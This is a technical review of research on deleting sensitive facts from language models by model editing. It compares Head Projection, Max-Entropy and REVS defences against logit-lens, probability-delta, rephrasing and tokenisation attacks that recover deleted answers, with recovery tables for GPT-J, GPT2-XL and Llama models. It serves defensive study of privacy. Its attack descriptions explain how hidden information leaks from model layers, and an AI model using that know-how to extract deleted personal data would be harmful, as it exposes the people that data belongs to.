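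This gives the search a second way to succeed when the answer is hard to suppress. It also allows the result in the last column of the table, where "Spain" loses only two points but drops to third place because "Madrid" and "the" have gained probability. The information about Spain may be almost untouched in that case.

The penalty also gives no gradient at a layer where the answer is itself the $k$-th most probable token, a case the paper does not discuss. $D_{\text{answer}}$ and $D_k$ are then the same number, so they cancel and the penalty equals $m$. With $k=1$, this happens whenever the answer is the top token, which is when the defence is most needed. For larger $k$, the answer may get stuck at rank $k$, although the optimiser's momentum or the penalties at other layers could move it past that rank. Taking the $k$-th highest probability among tokens other than the answer would avoid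 the problem.

### The Max-Entropy defence

The second loss uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H\!\left(D^{(\ell)}\right) = -\sum_{y\in V} D^{(\ell)}_y \log D^{(\ell)}_y$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary $V$. The defence maximises the average of $H$ over the chosen layers, so the penalty to minimise is $g = -H$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally probable. With natural logarithms, the maximum is $\log|V|$, or about 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) derives an equivalent form. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a distribution to the uniform one is $\log|V| - H$, so maximising entropy moves the distribution towards the uniform one.

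With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the maximum is $\log 4 = 1.386$:

| Distribution | Spain | Madrid | the | a | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| peaked on the answer | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.871 |
| peaked on another token | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.871 |
| nearly flat | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.386 |
| flat | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The first two rows have the same entropy because the formula depends only on the probabilities, not on which tokens have them, so the loss can be computed without specifying the answer. Flattening a distribution lowers the probability of any token that stands out, including a synonym or alternative spelling of the answer that Head Projection would ignore.

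This approach can leave the deleted answer easy to find. In the third row, the entropy matches the maximum to three decimal places, but "Spain" still ranks first, so an attack that sorts tokens by probability would find it. The problem can be worse with a full vocabulary. If the answer has a probability of 1% and the other 50,256 tokens share the rest equally, the entropy is 99.5% of its maximum, yet the answer is about 500 times as probable as any other token.

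The gradient helps explain why a search might stop there. For a token with lens score $s_y$,

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial s_y} = -D_y\left(\log D_y + H\right)$$

The push on a token therefore weakens as the token's probability falls. If all the other tokens are equally probable, a token that stands out at 1% gets a push only about one forty-fourth as strong as one at 50%.

#### Why it should also work against changes between layers

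The Max-Entropy defence doesn't directly penalize changes between layers, but it should make them smaller. If no token has a probability above 0.001 at either of two neighbouring layers, no token's probability can change by more than 0.001 between them, which rules out the jump from 0.01 to 0.16 that Head Projection allowed.

Still, Probability Delta ranks changes in probability however small they are. The defence works against this attack only if the remaining changes no longer favour the answer, which high entropy does not guarantee. The answer could also leak at the start of the defended range. If it is prominent at the last undefended layer and the next layer's distribution is flat, an attacker who looks for drops in probability could find it.

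#### What happens to the visible output

The defended layers include the last one, so the loss also flattens the model's actual output distribution. If it succeeded completely, the model would complete the prompt about the university in Madrid with a random token from its vocabulary. Real edits don't go that far, but a user could still get an odd word that is neither an answer nor a refusal. Head Projection changes the output less, because it only requires the answer to be outside the top $k$ tokens.

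A very flat output might also show an attacker which facts a developer has deleted, because an attacker who suspected an edit could try many prompts and look for unusual uncertainty. The developer could avoid this by using Empty Response at the output and Max-Entropy at the layers before it. The last few layers would then have to turn an almost flat reading into "dummy", and the 2023 study did not test whether one value vector can do that.

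#### Later versions of the entropy loss

Unlearning methods still use entropy losses, though the versions below apply them to the model's output, not to intermediate layers. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) replaces entropy with a loss based on the largest and the average logit. This loss is zero only when all logits are equal, and it keeps a useful gradient when the distribution is nearly flat. If applied to lens readings, it might keep lowering the probability of an answer that stands out at only 1%.

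*BLADE* (2026), by contrast, stops optimising a token position once its entropy reaches a chosen fraction of the maximum, because further changes would needlessly disturb representations used for other text. That should limit damage, but a 99% cutoff would stop optimisation at the distribution above, where the answer still has a probability of 1%, far higher than any other token.

To save computation, *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) maximises entropy only among the original model's top tokens, and *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) approximates entropy from the most probable tokens. Either method could fail against an attacker who collects lists of candidate answers. If the loss evens out probability among the top 20 tokens without shifting any to other tokens, the deleted answer can remain in the top 20.

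### Choosing the layers

Patil and colleagues defend the layers that their attacks read and every later layer. These are layers 8–9 and 16–28 in GPT-J, 36–48 in GPT2-XL, and 23–32 in Llama-2-7B. They say they chose these sets by tuning but do not report results for the alternatives.

The later layers matter because a low reading at layer 21 doesn't prevent later attention heads from bringing the answer back at layer 22. An attacker could then read it there, or the model could output it. The new loss must include the last layer to be a deletion objective, since a loss on layers 17 to 21 alone would not directly constrain what the model outputs.

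The published layer sets have some gaps. In GPT-J, layers 10 to 15 are undefended, presumably because the tuned attacks found little there. For Llama-2-7B, the Probability Delta attack starts at layer 21, two layers before the defence does. One of the sample commands on Ecosyste.ms defends only layers 8 to 9 and 16 to 23 of GPT-J, so copying it would leave the last five layers out of the margin loss.

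One set of layers may not suit every fact. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on facts about invented authors and another copy without the facts to be forgotten. The second copy predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly. When the researchers replaced one of its hidden states with the matching state from the first copy, it predicted all of them correctly. The first copy's state therefore already contained the answer at an intermediate layer, and later layers only had to read it out. The depth of that layer varied widely between prompts.

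For each answer token, TULIP picks the earliest layer such that the logit lens ranks the token first at that layer and every later one. It trains the hidden state at that layer to be orthogonal to the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Kim and colleagues argue that unlearning should leave the later layers intact, because the model needs them to read out other answers.

This need not conflict with a defence that covers every layer up to the output, because ROME's loss and its weight change involve different layers. A penalty at layer 28 only influences the choice of $v_*$, and ROME then changes one matrix at layer 6, so the weights that read out other answers stay the same. A developer could borrow the idea of choosing layers for each fact by running the lens on the unedited model and starting the defence at the layer where the answer first enters the top 20. Starting where it first ranks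 first would be too late, since an attacker with 20 guesses could find it in an earlier layer. Nobody has reported trying this with ROME or MEMIT.

### Settings and what they cost

The 2023 study tested both losses with one set of layers per model. It doesn't give values for the margin or the defence's $k$, or compare different values of either. The last two columns of this table are therefore inferred from the formulas.

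| Setting | Published choice | Reason to go further | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | attacked layers and later ones (15 in GPT-J) | leaves fewer places to read the answer | $v_*$ must meet more conditions, and each layer counts for less |
| $k$ | not given | protects against longer candidate lists | must move more tokens above the answer |
| Margin $m$ | not given | keeps the answer from slipping back into the top $k$ | forces the top tokens to be more even, and cannot exceed $1/k$ |
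| Edit strength | varies by editor and model | gives the search more room to lower the loss | larger changes to neighbouring facts |

For the Head Projection defence, a sensible starting value for $k$ is the attacker's whole budget. An attacker with 20 guesses might take all of them from one layer, so $k=4$ would leave an answer at rank 5 exposed. If the penalty is zero at every defended layer with $k=20$, no Head Projection attack on those layers can succeed with 20 guesses on the same prompt. But the margin can then be at most 0.05, and at that value the penalty is zero only if 20 tokens have exactly 5% each, so a practical margin would have to be much smaller.

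Even a small margin can keep penalizing a confident output after the answer has left the top $k$. Suppose the final distribution gives "dummy" 98%, "the" 1% and the answer, "Spain", almost nothing. With $k=2$ and $m=0.05$, the penalty is still about 0.04, so the search would keep raising the probability of the second token. Measuring the gap in logits instead of probabilities would avoid this, because even two very improbable tokens can have a large gap in logits.

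Edit strength depends on how far the search may move the value vector and how closely the weight change follows it. In the original MEMIT settings for GPT-J, Meng and colleagues keep the change to the hidden state below three quarters of that state's length. This kind of limit protects other facts, but it may prevent the search from finding a vector that hides the answer at 15 layers at once. The ROME settings that Patil and colleagues changed for Llama-2-7B included a similar limit. More optimisation steps, a looser limit or a smaller $\lambda_{KL}$ would make the new loss easier to lower but increase the risk of damage.

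ROME stops its search early once the loss falls to 0.05, and this rule also needs to change. Written as $-H$, the Max-Entropy loss is negative from the start, so the search would end at once unless the other terms outweigh it. Using $\log|V| - H$ fixes the sign, but the threshold still needs choosing. With Head Projection, averaging the penalty over layers can hide a failure at one of them. If 14 of GPT-J's 15 defended layers have no penalty and one has a penalty of 0.6, the average is 0.04, and the search can stop while the answer is still the top token at that layer. Checking the worst layer as well as the average would catch this.

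The choice of optimiser also matters. Constrained fine-tuning with either defence left GPT-J almost unedited, but *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (Patil, Sung and colleagues, 2025) used the Head Projection loss successfully with a rank-one LoRA update, another kind of fine-tuning. A developer should therefore check the rewrite score and the loss at each layer before running any attack, to confirm that the optimiser found an edit.

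## How far the defences lowered recovery, and why it did not reach zero

Patil and colleagues attacked the defended models the same way as the undefended ones, with 20 guesses per fact. Recovery was lowest for GPT-J with ROME and the Max-Entropy defence. On CounterFact, the Head Projection attack recovered 1.7% of the deleted answers (10 of 587) and Probability Delta recovered 2.4% (14 of 587). An attacker who combined the guesses from both attacks would recover between 14 and 24 answers, depending on how many answers both attacks found.

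### What "38% to 2.4%" compares

The paper sums up this result as a fall from 38% to 2.4% "without further damaging model knowledge". Both percentages are for Probability Delta on GPT-J with ROME, but the 38% is for edits with the Empty Response objective and the 2.4% is for edits with Max-Entropy. The two objectives cover different layers, and Empty Response, unlike Max-Entropy, never refers to the original answer. Fact Erasure is a fairer baseline, because it is switched on for both defences in the code instructions on Ecosyste.ms.

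| Objective (GPT-J, ROME, CounterFact) | Head Projection attack | Probability Delta attack | Neighbourhood damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Response | 36.84 | 37.65 | 3.76 |
| Fact Erasure | 22.15 | 25.38 | 8.74 |
| Head Projection defence | 4.43 | 20.27 | 6.35 |
| Max-Entropy defence | 1.70 | 2.39 | 6.27 |

Compared with Fact Erasure, Max-Entropy still cuts the Probability Delta attack's recovery rate about tenfold, from 25.4% to 2.4%. It does less damage to neighbouring facts than Fact Erasure but more than Empty Response, so the drop from 38% under Empty Response came with extra damage.

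Recovery near 2% might be below the floor, the rate that the same attack would reach on a model that had never learned the facts. The top tokens in a flattened distribution are almost arbitrary, and 20 random tokens from GPT-J's vocabulary would include the answer only 0.04% of the time. A very low rate may therefore mean that the defence scrambled the lens reading without removing the fact.

### Results for MEMIT and the other models

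In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of answers that the Head Projection attack recovered, and the second is the percentage for Probability Delta.

| Model, editor and dataset | Fact Erasure | Head Projection defence | Max-Entropy defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME, CounterFact | 22.2 / 25.4 | 4.4 / 20.3 | 1.7 / 2.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME, zsRE | 41.4 / 43.8 | 31.3 / 56.8 | 2.9 / 2.4 |
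| GPT-J, MEMIT, CounterFact | 39.2 / 46.2 | 19.4 / 38.3 | 34.2 / 39.0 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, zsRE | 42.5 / 42.1 | 53.5 / 72.5 | 39.9 / 38.1 |
| GPT2-XL, ROME, CounterFact | 35.6 / 40.9 | 6.3 / 41.4 | 6.3 / 41.4 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT, CounterFact | 55.6 / 41.7 | 21.0 / 41.3 | 21.9 / 61.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME, CounterFact | 15.9 / 26.0 | 3.4 / 4.7 | 3.1 / 4.6 |

Max-Entropy lowers recovery by both attacks to below 5% in three of the seven rows, all with ROME. With MEMIT on GPT-J, it improves on Fact Erasure by only 3 to 7 points. On zsRE, recovery by Probability Delta is 38.1% with Max-Entropy and 42.1% with Fact Erasure. Patil and colleagues describe a larger drop, from 72.5% to 38.1%, but the 72.5% is the rate with the Head Projection defence.

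On GPT2-XL, neither defence improves on Fact Erasure against Probability Delta. With ROME, the attack still recovers 41% of the answers under either defence. With MEMIT, Max-Entropy raises recovery from 42% to 61%. The ROME results need some caution because the two defences have identical recovery rates, to two decimal places, for both white-box attacks. Their rates for the black-box attack differ, so the defences were probably run separately, and one pair of numbers may be a copying error.

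Recovery from Llama-2-7B is low, but deleting a single fact changed accuracy on neighbouring facts by about 17 points. Fact Erasure did 16 points of damage and Empty Response 15, so the new losses are not the main cause. The damage probably comes from the ROME settings the researchers chose for this model. This damage doesn't explain the low recovery, since Fact Erasure did almost as much and left several times as many answers recoverable.

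The best results therefore come from GPT-J, which may be an unusually easy case. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* found that GPT-J is easier to edit than GPT2-XL or Llama-2-7B, and warns that this makes GPT-J a poor model for judging editing methods. When editing a single layer, MEMIT could handle batches of up to 4,096 facts in GPT-J, 1,024 in GPT2-XL and 256 in Llama-2-7B.

### A loss fitted to one attack

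One explanation for the remaining leaks is that each loss blocks only the kind of attack it was designed to stop. The Head Projection defence is the best example. Its loss limits the answer's rank at each layer but does not stop its probability from rising sharply between layers. On GPT-J with ROME and CounterFact, the defence cuts recovery by the Head Projection attack from 22% to 4%, but recovery by Probability Delta only from 25% to 20%. On zsRE, Probability Delta recovers 57% of the answers after this defence, more than after Fact Erasure.

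This explanation doesn't account for every result. On zsRE with MEMIT, the Head Projection attack recovers 54% of the answers despite the defence designed against it, compared with 43% after Fact Erasure. On Llama-2-7B, the same defence limits the Probability Delta attack to 5% recovery.

In the introduction to the 2023 preprint, Patil and colleagues write that the defences "fare worse" against attacks they were not designed for. In the conference version, they write that the defences "fare well" against a second white-box attack, although the results for the two defences did not change. "Fare well" suits Max-Entropy on GPT-J with ROME and both defences on Llama-2-7B, but "fare worse" is more accurate for Head Projection on GPT-J and both defences on GPT2-XL.

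The Probability Delta attack was also only partly unforeseen, because the defences on GPT-J cover every layer it reads. Those layers include 8 and 9, which a developer who knew only about the Head Projection attack would have had little reason to defend. Max-Entropy's success shows that its loss can work against a second attack when the developer knows which layers that attack will read.

A real attacker could also adapt the attack to the defence, for example by trying layers 10 to 15 of GPT-J, which the defence leaves out. The 2.4% is therefore best read as a minimum for what this kind of attack can recover.

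A tokenizer normally splits a word into tokens in one standard way, but someone who runs the model can enter the same word split differently. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) uses these alternative tokenisations, which the 2023 defences did not address, to recover edited and unlearned facts without access to the original model or knowledge of the method that changed it. Fine-tuning suppresses answers recovered this way better than editing does, but its side effects on other knowledge are 5.2 times as large.

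### Weaker edits or more layers in MEMIT

With Max-Entropy, MEMIT leaks more than ROME in every setting where both were tested. Patil and colleagues again suggest that this may be because MEMIT spreads its edits over several layers or because the two methods' edits differ in strength. Their experiments cannot separate these explanations, because every MEMIT edit used several layers and every ROME edit used one.

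Some results favour edit strength. On GPT-J with CounterFact, Max-Entropy edits leave 3.6% of the answer's original output probability with MEMIT and 0.3% with ROME. MEMIT also does about half as much damage to neighbouring facts. (The paper says that MEMIT does better than ROME on the rewrite score, but in its own table ROME scores higher in ten of the twelve GPT-J comparisons.)

*One Mask to Rule Them All* found that MEMIT can do much less damage than ROME to a model's ability to predict ordinary text. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose in GPT-2 XL from 17.8 to an average of 44.5 after single ROME edits, but only to 17.9 after a batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits.

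A weaker effect on the output can't explain all the leaks. On zsRE with Max-Entropy, both editors leave about 9% of the answer's original probability, but the Head Projection attack recovers 2.9% of the answers after ROME and 39.9% after MEMIT. On GPT2-XL, the two editors also have almost equal rewrite scores and neighbourhood damage, but more answers leak after MEMIT (21.9%) than after ROME (6.3%).

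MEMIT spreads an edit across several layers. In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the share assigned to one layer and added it directly to that layer's MLP output, without changing any weights. This raised the probability of the new answer by almost 1 at the last edited layer, by less than 0.7 at earlier layers, and by less than 0.1 at the first layer. They found this pattern in GPT-J, GPT2-XL and Llama 3.

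A small effect at the first layer is partly intended, because in the GPT-J setup MEMIT edits six layers and assigns the first only a sixth of the change. But the shares also point in the wrong direction. The further a layer is from the last edited one, the less its output resembles what a separate search at that layer finds. When the researchers edited a single layer, a vector found by such a search succeeded more than three times as often, on average, as MEMIT's share.

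This could matter more for a defence than for an ordinary edit. The Max-Entropy search looks for a target state that gives flat readings at many layers at once, and MEMIT's weight changes only approximate that state. The approximation may be close enough to remove the answer from the output while the middle layers still reveal it. This is an inference, because Li, Wang and colleagues tested how well MEMIT inserts facts, not deletes them. The 2023 study spread its GPT-J edits over only three layers, which should reduce the problem.

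Running Max-Entropy with ROME's and MEMIT's formulas, each on one layer and on several, would be a fairly simple way to separate the effect of strength from that of spreading the edit across layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* treats MEMIT's least-squares formula and its spreading rule as independent parts, so MEMIT can run on a single layer and a ROME edit can be spread over several. When both editors inserted facts by changing one layer of GPT-J, their overall scores were identical, at 92.34, so the formula alone seems to make little difference to ordinary edits. The experiment would show whether the same holds for deletion.

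### One early vector and a limit on damage

Both editors search for one vector at one token position, fairly early in the network. In GPT-J, this vector has 4,096 numbers and must lower the penalty at 15 layers. The attention heads and MLPs above the edit keep their weights, and some of them can supply the answer through other paths in the network. *One Mask to Rule Them All* suggests that editors of this type may only be able to suppress knowledge, not change it.

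GPT-J with ROME is a counterexample to the strongest version of this explanation, because one vector at layer 6 was enough to hide all but 10 of the 587 answers from the Head Projection attack. Lack of freedom may still explain those 10, or the failures on GPT2-XL, where the vector has only 1,600 numbers.

A developer could diagnose each failure by checking the loss twice, once with the trial vector in place and once after the weights change. A high loss at the first check means the search found no suitable vector. If the loss is low at first but high after the edit, the weight update did not reproduce the vector well enough. If it is low both times and the attack still succeeds, the loss measures the wrong thing. The published tables give recovery rates, damage and rewrite scores but not the loss at either check, so they don't show which of these happened.

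Loosening the limits on the search usually means allowing larger changes, which can damage other facts. With Max-Entropy and ROME on GPT-J, deleting one fact already changes accuracy on its neighbours by 6.3 points. GPT-J gets about 34% of the single-token CounterFact answers right. If its accuracy on the neighbouring facts is similar, a 6.3-point drop would mean losing nearly a fifth of its correct answers there. MEMIT changes neighbour accuracy by 3.3 points, so its edits could be made stronger before they did as much damage as ROME's. Nobody has tested whether MEMIT would still leak more than ROME if both did the same amount of damage.

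### The rephrasing attack

The lens attacks use the exact prompt from the edit, while the Input Rephrasing attack rewords it and needs only the model's outputs. For example, it might use "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in" after an edit made with the prompt "The Autonomous University of Madrid is located in the country of". Patil and colleagues use four paraphrases and sample five answers to each, which gives up to 20 candidates.

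Repeated sampling makes a small leftover probability dangerous. If the answer has a probability of $p$ on every paraphrase, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^{20}$$

This attack recovers the answer 18% of the time for $p=0.01$ and 64% of the time for $p=0.05$. Even when an edit reduces the answer's probability on reworded prompts to a few per cent, the attack can still recover it more often than not.

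The paraphrases come from DIPPER, a language model trained for rewording. The researchers gave it the full sentence, including the answer, kept the paraphrases that ended with the answer, and then cut the answer off. An outsider who doesn't know the answer couldn't do this, but could write a few rewordings by hand.

The table shows the percentage of answers that the attack recovered at $B=20$.

| Model, editor and dataset | Empty Response | Fact Erasure | Head Projection defence | Max-Entropy defence | Input Rephrasing defence |
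|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME, CounterFact | 29.0 | 22.8 | 27.8 | 27.9 | 29.3 |
| GPT-J, ROME, zsRE | 13.0 | 15.6 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 29.1 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, CounterFact | 49.3 | 34.1 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 41.9 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, zsRE | 29.3 | 22.2 | 28.2 | 29.7 | 27.8 |
| GPT2-XL, ROME, CounterFact | 5.6 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 27.4 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT, CounterFact | 50.4 | 17.7 | 18.0 | 18.1 | 32.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME, CounterFact | 56.1 | 51.4 | 55.1 | 52.9 | 70.1 |

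The lens defences do best on GPT-J with ROME and Max-Entropy, where the rephrasing attack still recovers 28% of the CounterFact answers and 19% of the zsRE answers. Patil and colleagues say in their conference slides that the black-box rate "seems unchanged". That is true compared with Empty Response on CounterFact (29.0% and 27.9%), but both lens defences do worse than Fact Erasure in all four GPT-J rows. Most of these differences are small, but with MEMIT on CounterFact, Max-Entropy raises recovery from 34% to 51%, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. A search that must satisfy conditions at many layers for one prompt may find a vector that works less well for other prompts.

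MEMIT again tends to leak more than ROME, which may be partly because it spreads its edits over several layers. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) found that spreading MEMIT's edits over more layers made them overfit less to the edited fact but slightly weakened their effect on paraphrases.

### Why training on paraphrases did not help

The Input Rephrasing defence applies Fact Erasure to the original prompt and five paraphrases at the same time. The same model writes the paraphrases for both the defence and the attack, which should favour the defence. Even so, the rephrasing attack succeeds more often against Input Rephrasing than against plain Fact Erasure in all seven rows. On GPT2-XL with ROME, recovery rises from 6% to 27%.

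Patil and colleagues found that the defence works when the attack uses exactly the paraphrases from training, but fails when the wording differs at all. The edit has apparently fitted six particular prompts rather than the fact behind them. ROME may contribute to this because it averages the subject's key only over random passages placed before the subject, while a paraphrase can also rename the subject or express the relation differently. If the new wording gives a very different key, the edit will have little effect.

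Another cause is that the edits became weaker. One vector now had to work for six prompts, and the search often failed to suppress the answer even on the original prompt. On Llama-2-7B, adding the paraphrases lowered the rewrite score from 98.5% to 68.2% and the neighbourhood damage from 16.2 to 4.7 points. On zsRE with ROME, the rewrite score fell from 94.8% to 80.6%. The weaker edits also helped the lens attacks. On GPT-J with ROME and CounterFact, Head Projection recovered 56% of the answers, compared with 22% after plain Fact Erasure.

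Patil and colleagues could lower the success of the rephrasing attack by making the edits more aggressive, but this changed accuracy by 4.7 points on random facts and 27.8 points on neighbouring facts. The closest results in their tables come from constrained fine-tuning of GPT-J, where training on paraphrases lowered recovery to 13% with about the same change in accuracy.

The paraphrases probably did not cause that damage, because the same fine-tuning with plain Fact Erasure did equal damage. Without paraphrases, the rephrasing attack recovered 29% of the answers, and training on them more than halved that rate. The idea may therefore be sound but need an editor with more freedom than ROME has. The GPT2-XL results do not support this, however. In the conference version, fine-tuning GPT2-XL did only about 3 points of neighbourhood damage, and recovery was 50% without the paraphrases and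 53% with them.

### "Tractable but difficult"

Patil and colleagues conclude that deleting sensitive information is "a tractable but difficult problem". The results for Max-Entropy with ROME are the best evidence that it is tractable. Changing a single matrix with this loss can hide almost every answer from two attacks that would otherwise recover at least a quarter of them.

An attacker who has the weights can also rephrase the question, so a defence protects a fact only as well as it resists the most successful attack. The next table gives the highest percentage of facts that any one of the three attacks recovered with 20 guesses.

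| Model, editor and dataset | Fact Erasure | Head Projection defence | Max-Entropy defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME, CounterFact | 25.4 | 27.8 | 27.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME, zsRE | 43.8 | 56.8 | 18.5 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, CounterFact | 46.2 | 42.8 | 50.8 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, zsRE | 42.5 | 72.5 | 39.9 |
| GPT2-XL, ROME, CounterFact | 40.9 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT, CounterFact | 55.6 | 41.3 | 61.3 |
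| Llama-2-7B, ROME, CounterFact | 51.4 | 55.1 | 52.9 |

By this measure, Max-Entropy is clearly better than Fact Erasure only for zsRE with ROME, and the Head Projection defence is clearly better only for GPT2-XL with MEMIT. In the setting that produced the headline 2.4% figure, neither defence is better than Fact Erasure. The highest rate stays at 18% or higher in every combination in the table.

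These numbers support "tractable" for the narrower task of hiding an answer from the logit lens at known layers when the attacker uses the original prompt. For the paper's own threat model, they are better evidence for "difficult". On their conference poster, Patil and colleagues call protection against both white-box and black-box attacks "an open problem", which fits the results better.

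## Deleting many items, multi-token strings and facts about images

The recovery rates so far come from deleting one fact at a time, each with a one-token answer. Real requests would often be different, because an email address takes several tokens, a company might have to delete hundreds of addresses at once, and some models also answer questions about pictures.

### What it takes to recover a string

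The logit lens predicts one token at a time, so an attacker who wants a six-token address needs six readings, each from a prompt that includes the earlier tokens. With 20 candidates per token, two unknown tokens give 400 combinations and six give 64 million. A deletion method may therefore need to hide only part of a string.

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, rely on this idea. They sampled 15,000 sentences from a public training corpus and found 205 email addresses and 203 URLs that Llama-3-8B had memorised, and 288 email addresses that GPT-J had memorised. They also fine-tuned both models on invented social security numbers. Every method in their comparison deletes only the two rarest tokens of each string. For example, an invented address for a David Lewis splits into "le", "wis", ".d", "avid", "@email" and ".com", and the methods target "wis" and "avid". They deleted the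 whole set of 50 addresses, 50 URLs or 20 social security numbers before testing anything.

A token's score is $r/k$, capped at 1, where $r$ is its rank in the list of predictions and $k=100$. The string gets the score of its better-hidden token, because an attacker needs both. If one token ranks 5th and the other 90th, the string scores 90%. Higher scores are better for the defender, unlike attack success rates.

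For attacks on hidden states, the worst layer counts:

$$\text{resistance} = \min_{\ell}\;\max_{t}\;\text{Score}_\ell(t)$$

This is strict in that a leak at any layer lowers the score, but the formula counts a leak only if both tokens are exposed at the same layer. Suppose "wis" ranks first at layer 15 and 500th at layer 25, and the ranks are reversed for "avid". The string then scores 100% at both layers, although an attacker who merged the two lists would have both tokens. Finding each token's worst layer first, then taking the better-hidden token, would catch this leak.

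### How REVS lowers a token's rank

REVS edits the matrix that ROME edits, the MLP's output matrix, but one column at a time. Each column belongs to one neuron, and the MLP adds it to the residual stream in proportion to how active that neuron is. Multiplying a column by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it promotes. For each target token, the method works as follows:

1. Apply the unembedding matrix to each layer's MLP output, and choose the layers where the target ranks high.
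2. Among the neurons most active on the prompt (the top 1,000 in Llama-3-8B), pick the one whose column promotes the target most.
3. Convert that column into one score per vocabulary token, and replace the target's score with a low value, at first −10.
4. Convert the scores back into a column with the pseudoinverse of the unembedding matrix. Llama-3-8B has 128,256 tokens but only 4,096 numbers per column, so the result is approximate. Check the target's new rank, adjust its score and repeat until the rank is near 105,000.
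5. Move on to the next neuron until the target ranks around 750th at that layer, or until the layer reaches its limit of 45 edited neurons for emails and 130 for social security numbers.

This procedure needs no gradient descent and works directly on the intermediate layers. It also changes the model less than switching neurons off does. When Ashuach and colleagues set five neurons to zero in GPT-J, the email score reached 74%, but the model could no longer reproduce any of the other addresses. REVS leaves attention heads unchanged, and these may carry an answer past an edit. They leave attacks on attention modules to future work.

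### Why the bottom of the list matters

The tests use three attacks. The logit-lens attack takes the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring tokens at every layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so this gives up to 6,400 candidates per token, compared with 20 in the 2023 study. The delta attack works like Probability Delta, but takes the 100 largest changes in lens scores, whether up or down. The perturbation attack inserts random characters into the prompt and repeats the logit-lens attack.

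Bottom-ranked tokens can reveal a deletion. Few edits stop once the answer is as unlikely as tokens unrelated to the prompt, and a loss that keeps lowering its probability can push it below them. A randomly ranked token would fall in the bottom 100 less than 0.1% of the time, so finding "avid" there after a prompt about David Lewis would suggest that someone had suppressed it. Some junk tokens probably rank at the bottom for every prompt, but an attacker could rule those out by comparing prompts. REVS avoids the problem by aiming for a rank near 750, outside the top 100 but far from the bottom. However, the published score measures only distance from the top, so it is unclear how a token found at the bottom affects the results.

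### Results for emails, URLs and social security numbers

The table gives scores for Llama-3-8B at $k=100$. Specificity is the percentage of other strings of the same kind that the model still reproduces exactly. Higher is better in every column.

| Strings | Method | Specificity | Logit-lens attack | Delta attack | Perturbation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | none | 100 | 0.0 | 96.8 | 92.1 |
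| | MEMIT | 22.7 | 30.7 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| | Head Projection defence | 4.2 | 3.1 | 97.9 | 94.4 |
| | Max-Entropy defence | 1.4 | 5.2 | 98.2 | 95.3 |
| | REVS | 82.2 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Emails | none | 100 | 0.0 | 91.2 | 36.6 |
| | MEMIT | 24.8 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 63.0 |
| | Head Projection defence | 20.4 | 64.3 | 92.1 | 61.6 |
| | Max-Entropy defence | 20.2 | 69.8 | 92.5 | 62.5 |
| | REVS | 65.7 | 59.7 | 91.9 | 71.5 |
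| URLs | none | 100 | 0.0 | 91.0 | 36.0 |
| | MEMIT | 12.0 | 34.4 | 92.9 | 39.4 |
| | Head Projection defence | 7.3 | 26.3 | 93.6 | 33.6 |
| | Max-Entropy defence | 8.1 | 32.9 | 94.9 | 39.5 |
| | REVS | 30.9 | 78.2 | 92.0 | 79.8 |

On social security numbers, the two defences from 2023 fail almost completely. A score of 3 to 5 means that the better-hidden token still ranked about fourth or fifth on average. Yet the model also lost nearly all the numbers it was supposed to keep. Both can happen because a drop of a few places stops the model from reproducing a number exactly but leaves the token in a list of 100 candidates.

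On emails, both defences hide the targets slightly better than REVS does, but the model keeps only a fifth of the other addresses after either defence, compared with two thirds after REVS.

The delta attack is little help in judging any method. The unedited models already score 91 to 97 against it, so it rarely finds these strings even when they are fully present.

The scores for the final output (the paper's "efficacy") match the logit-lens scores in every row of the table, so on Llama-3-8B the intermediate layers revealed nothing beyond what the output did. GPT-J's results were more like those of the 2023 models. Its email score after REVS was 97.2% at the output but 81.1% across all layers, and after MEMIT it was 88.2% at the output and 79.6% across all layers.

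The Head Projection defence also did much better on GPT-J. It scored 80% on social security numbers, with a specificity of 29%. On emails it did about as well as REVS, with a lens score of 82.6% against 81.1% and a specificity of 76% against 69%.

Ashuach and colleagues ran these rival methods themselves and searched a wide range of settings for each, but they had to adapt MEMIT to prompts with no clear subject, so they used the last characters of the prompt as the subject and left the relation empty. For social security numbers on Llama-3-8B they kept only 20 characters, fewer than the phrase "Social Security Number" contains. If the edit used only those characters, it couldn't tell one person from another, which would explain why deleting some numbers destroyed the rest. On GPT-J, where they kept 200 characters, MEMIT had a specificity of 84%. They don't give the character limit for the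 Head Projection and Max-Entropy defences, but these extend the same editor and may have had the same problem.

### Longer passages

A different group tested REVS in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026). They deleted 634 passages of 20 tokens that OLMo-7B can continue from memory, one passage at a time. After REVS, the model still closely reproduced 12.6% of the passages when it always chose its most probable token. When they generated 21 outputs per passage by several methods, including random sampling, the model reproduced 32.0% of the passages at least once.

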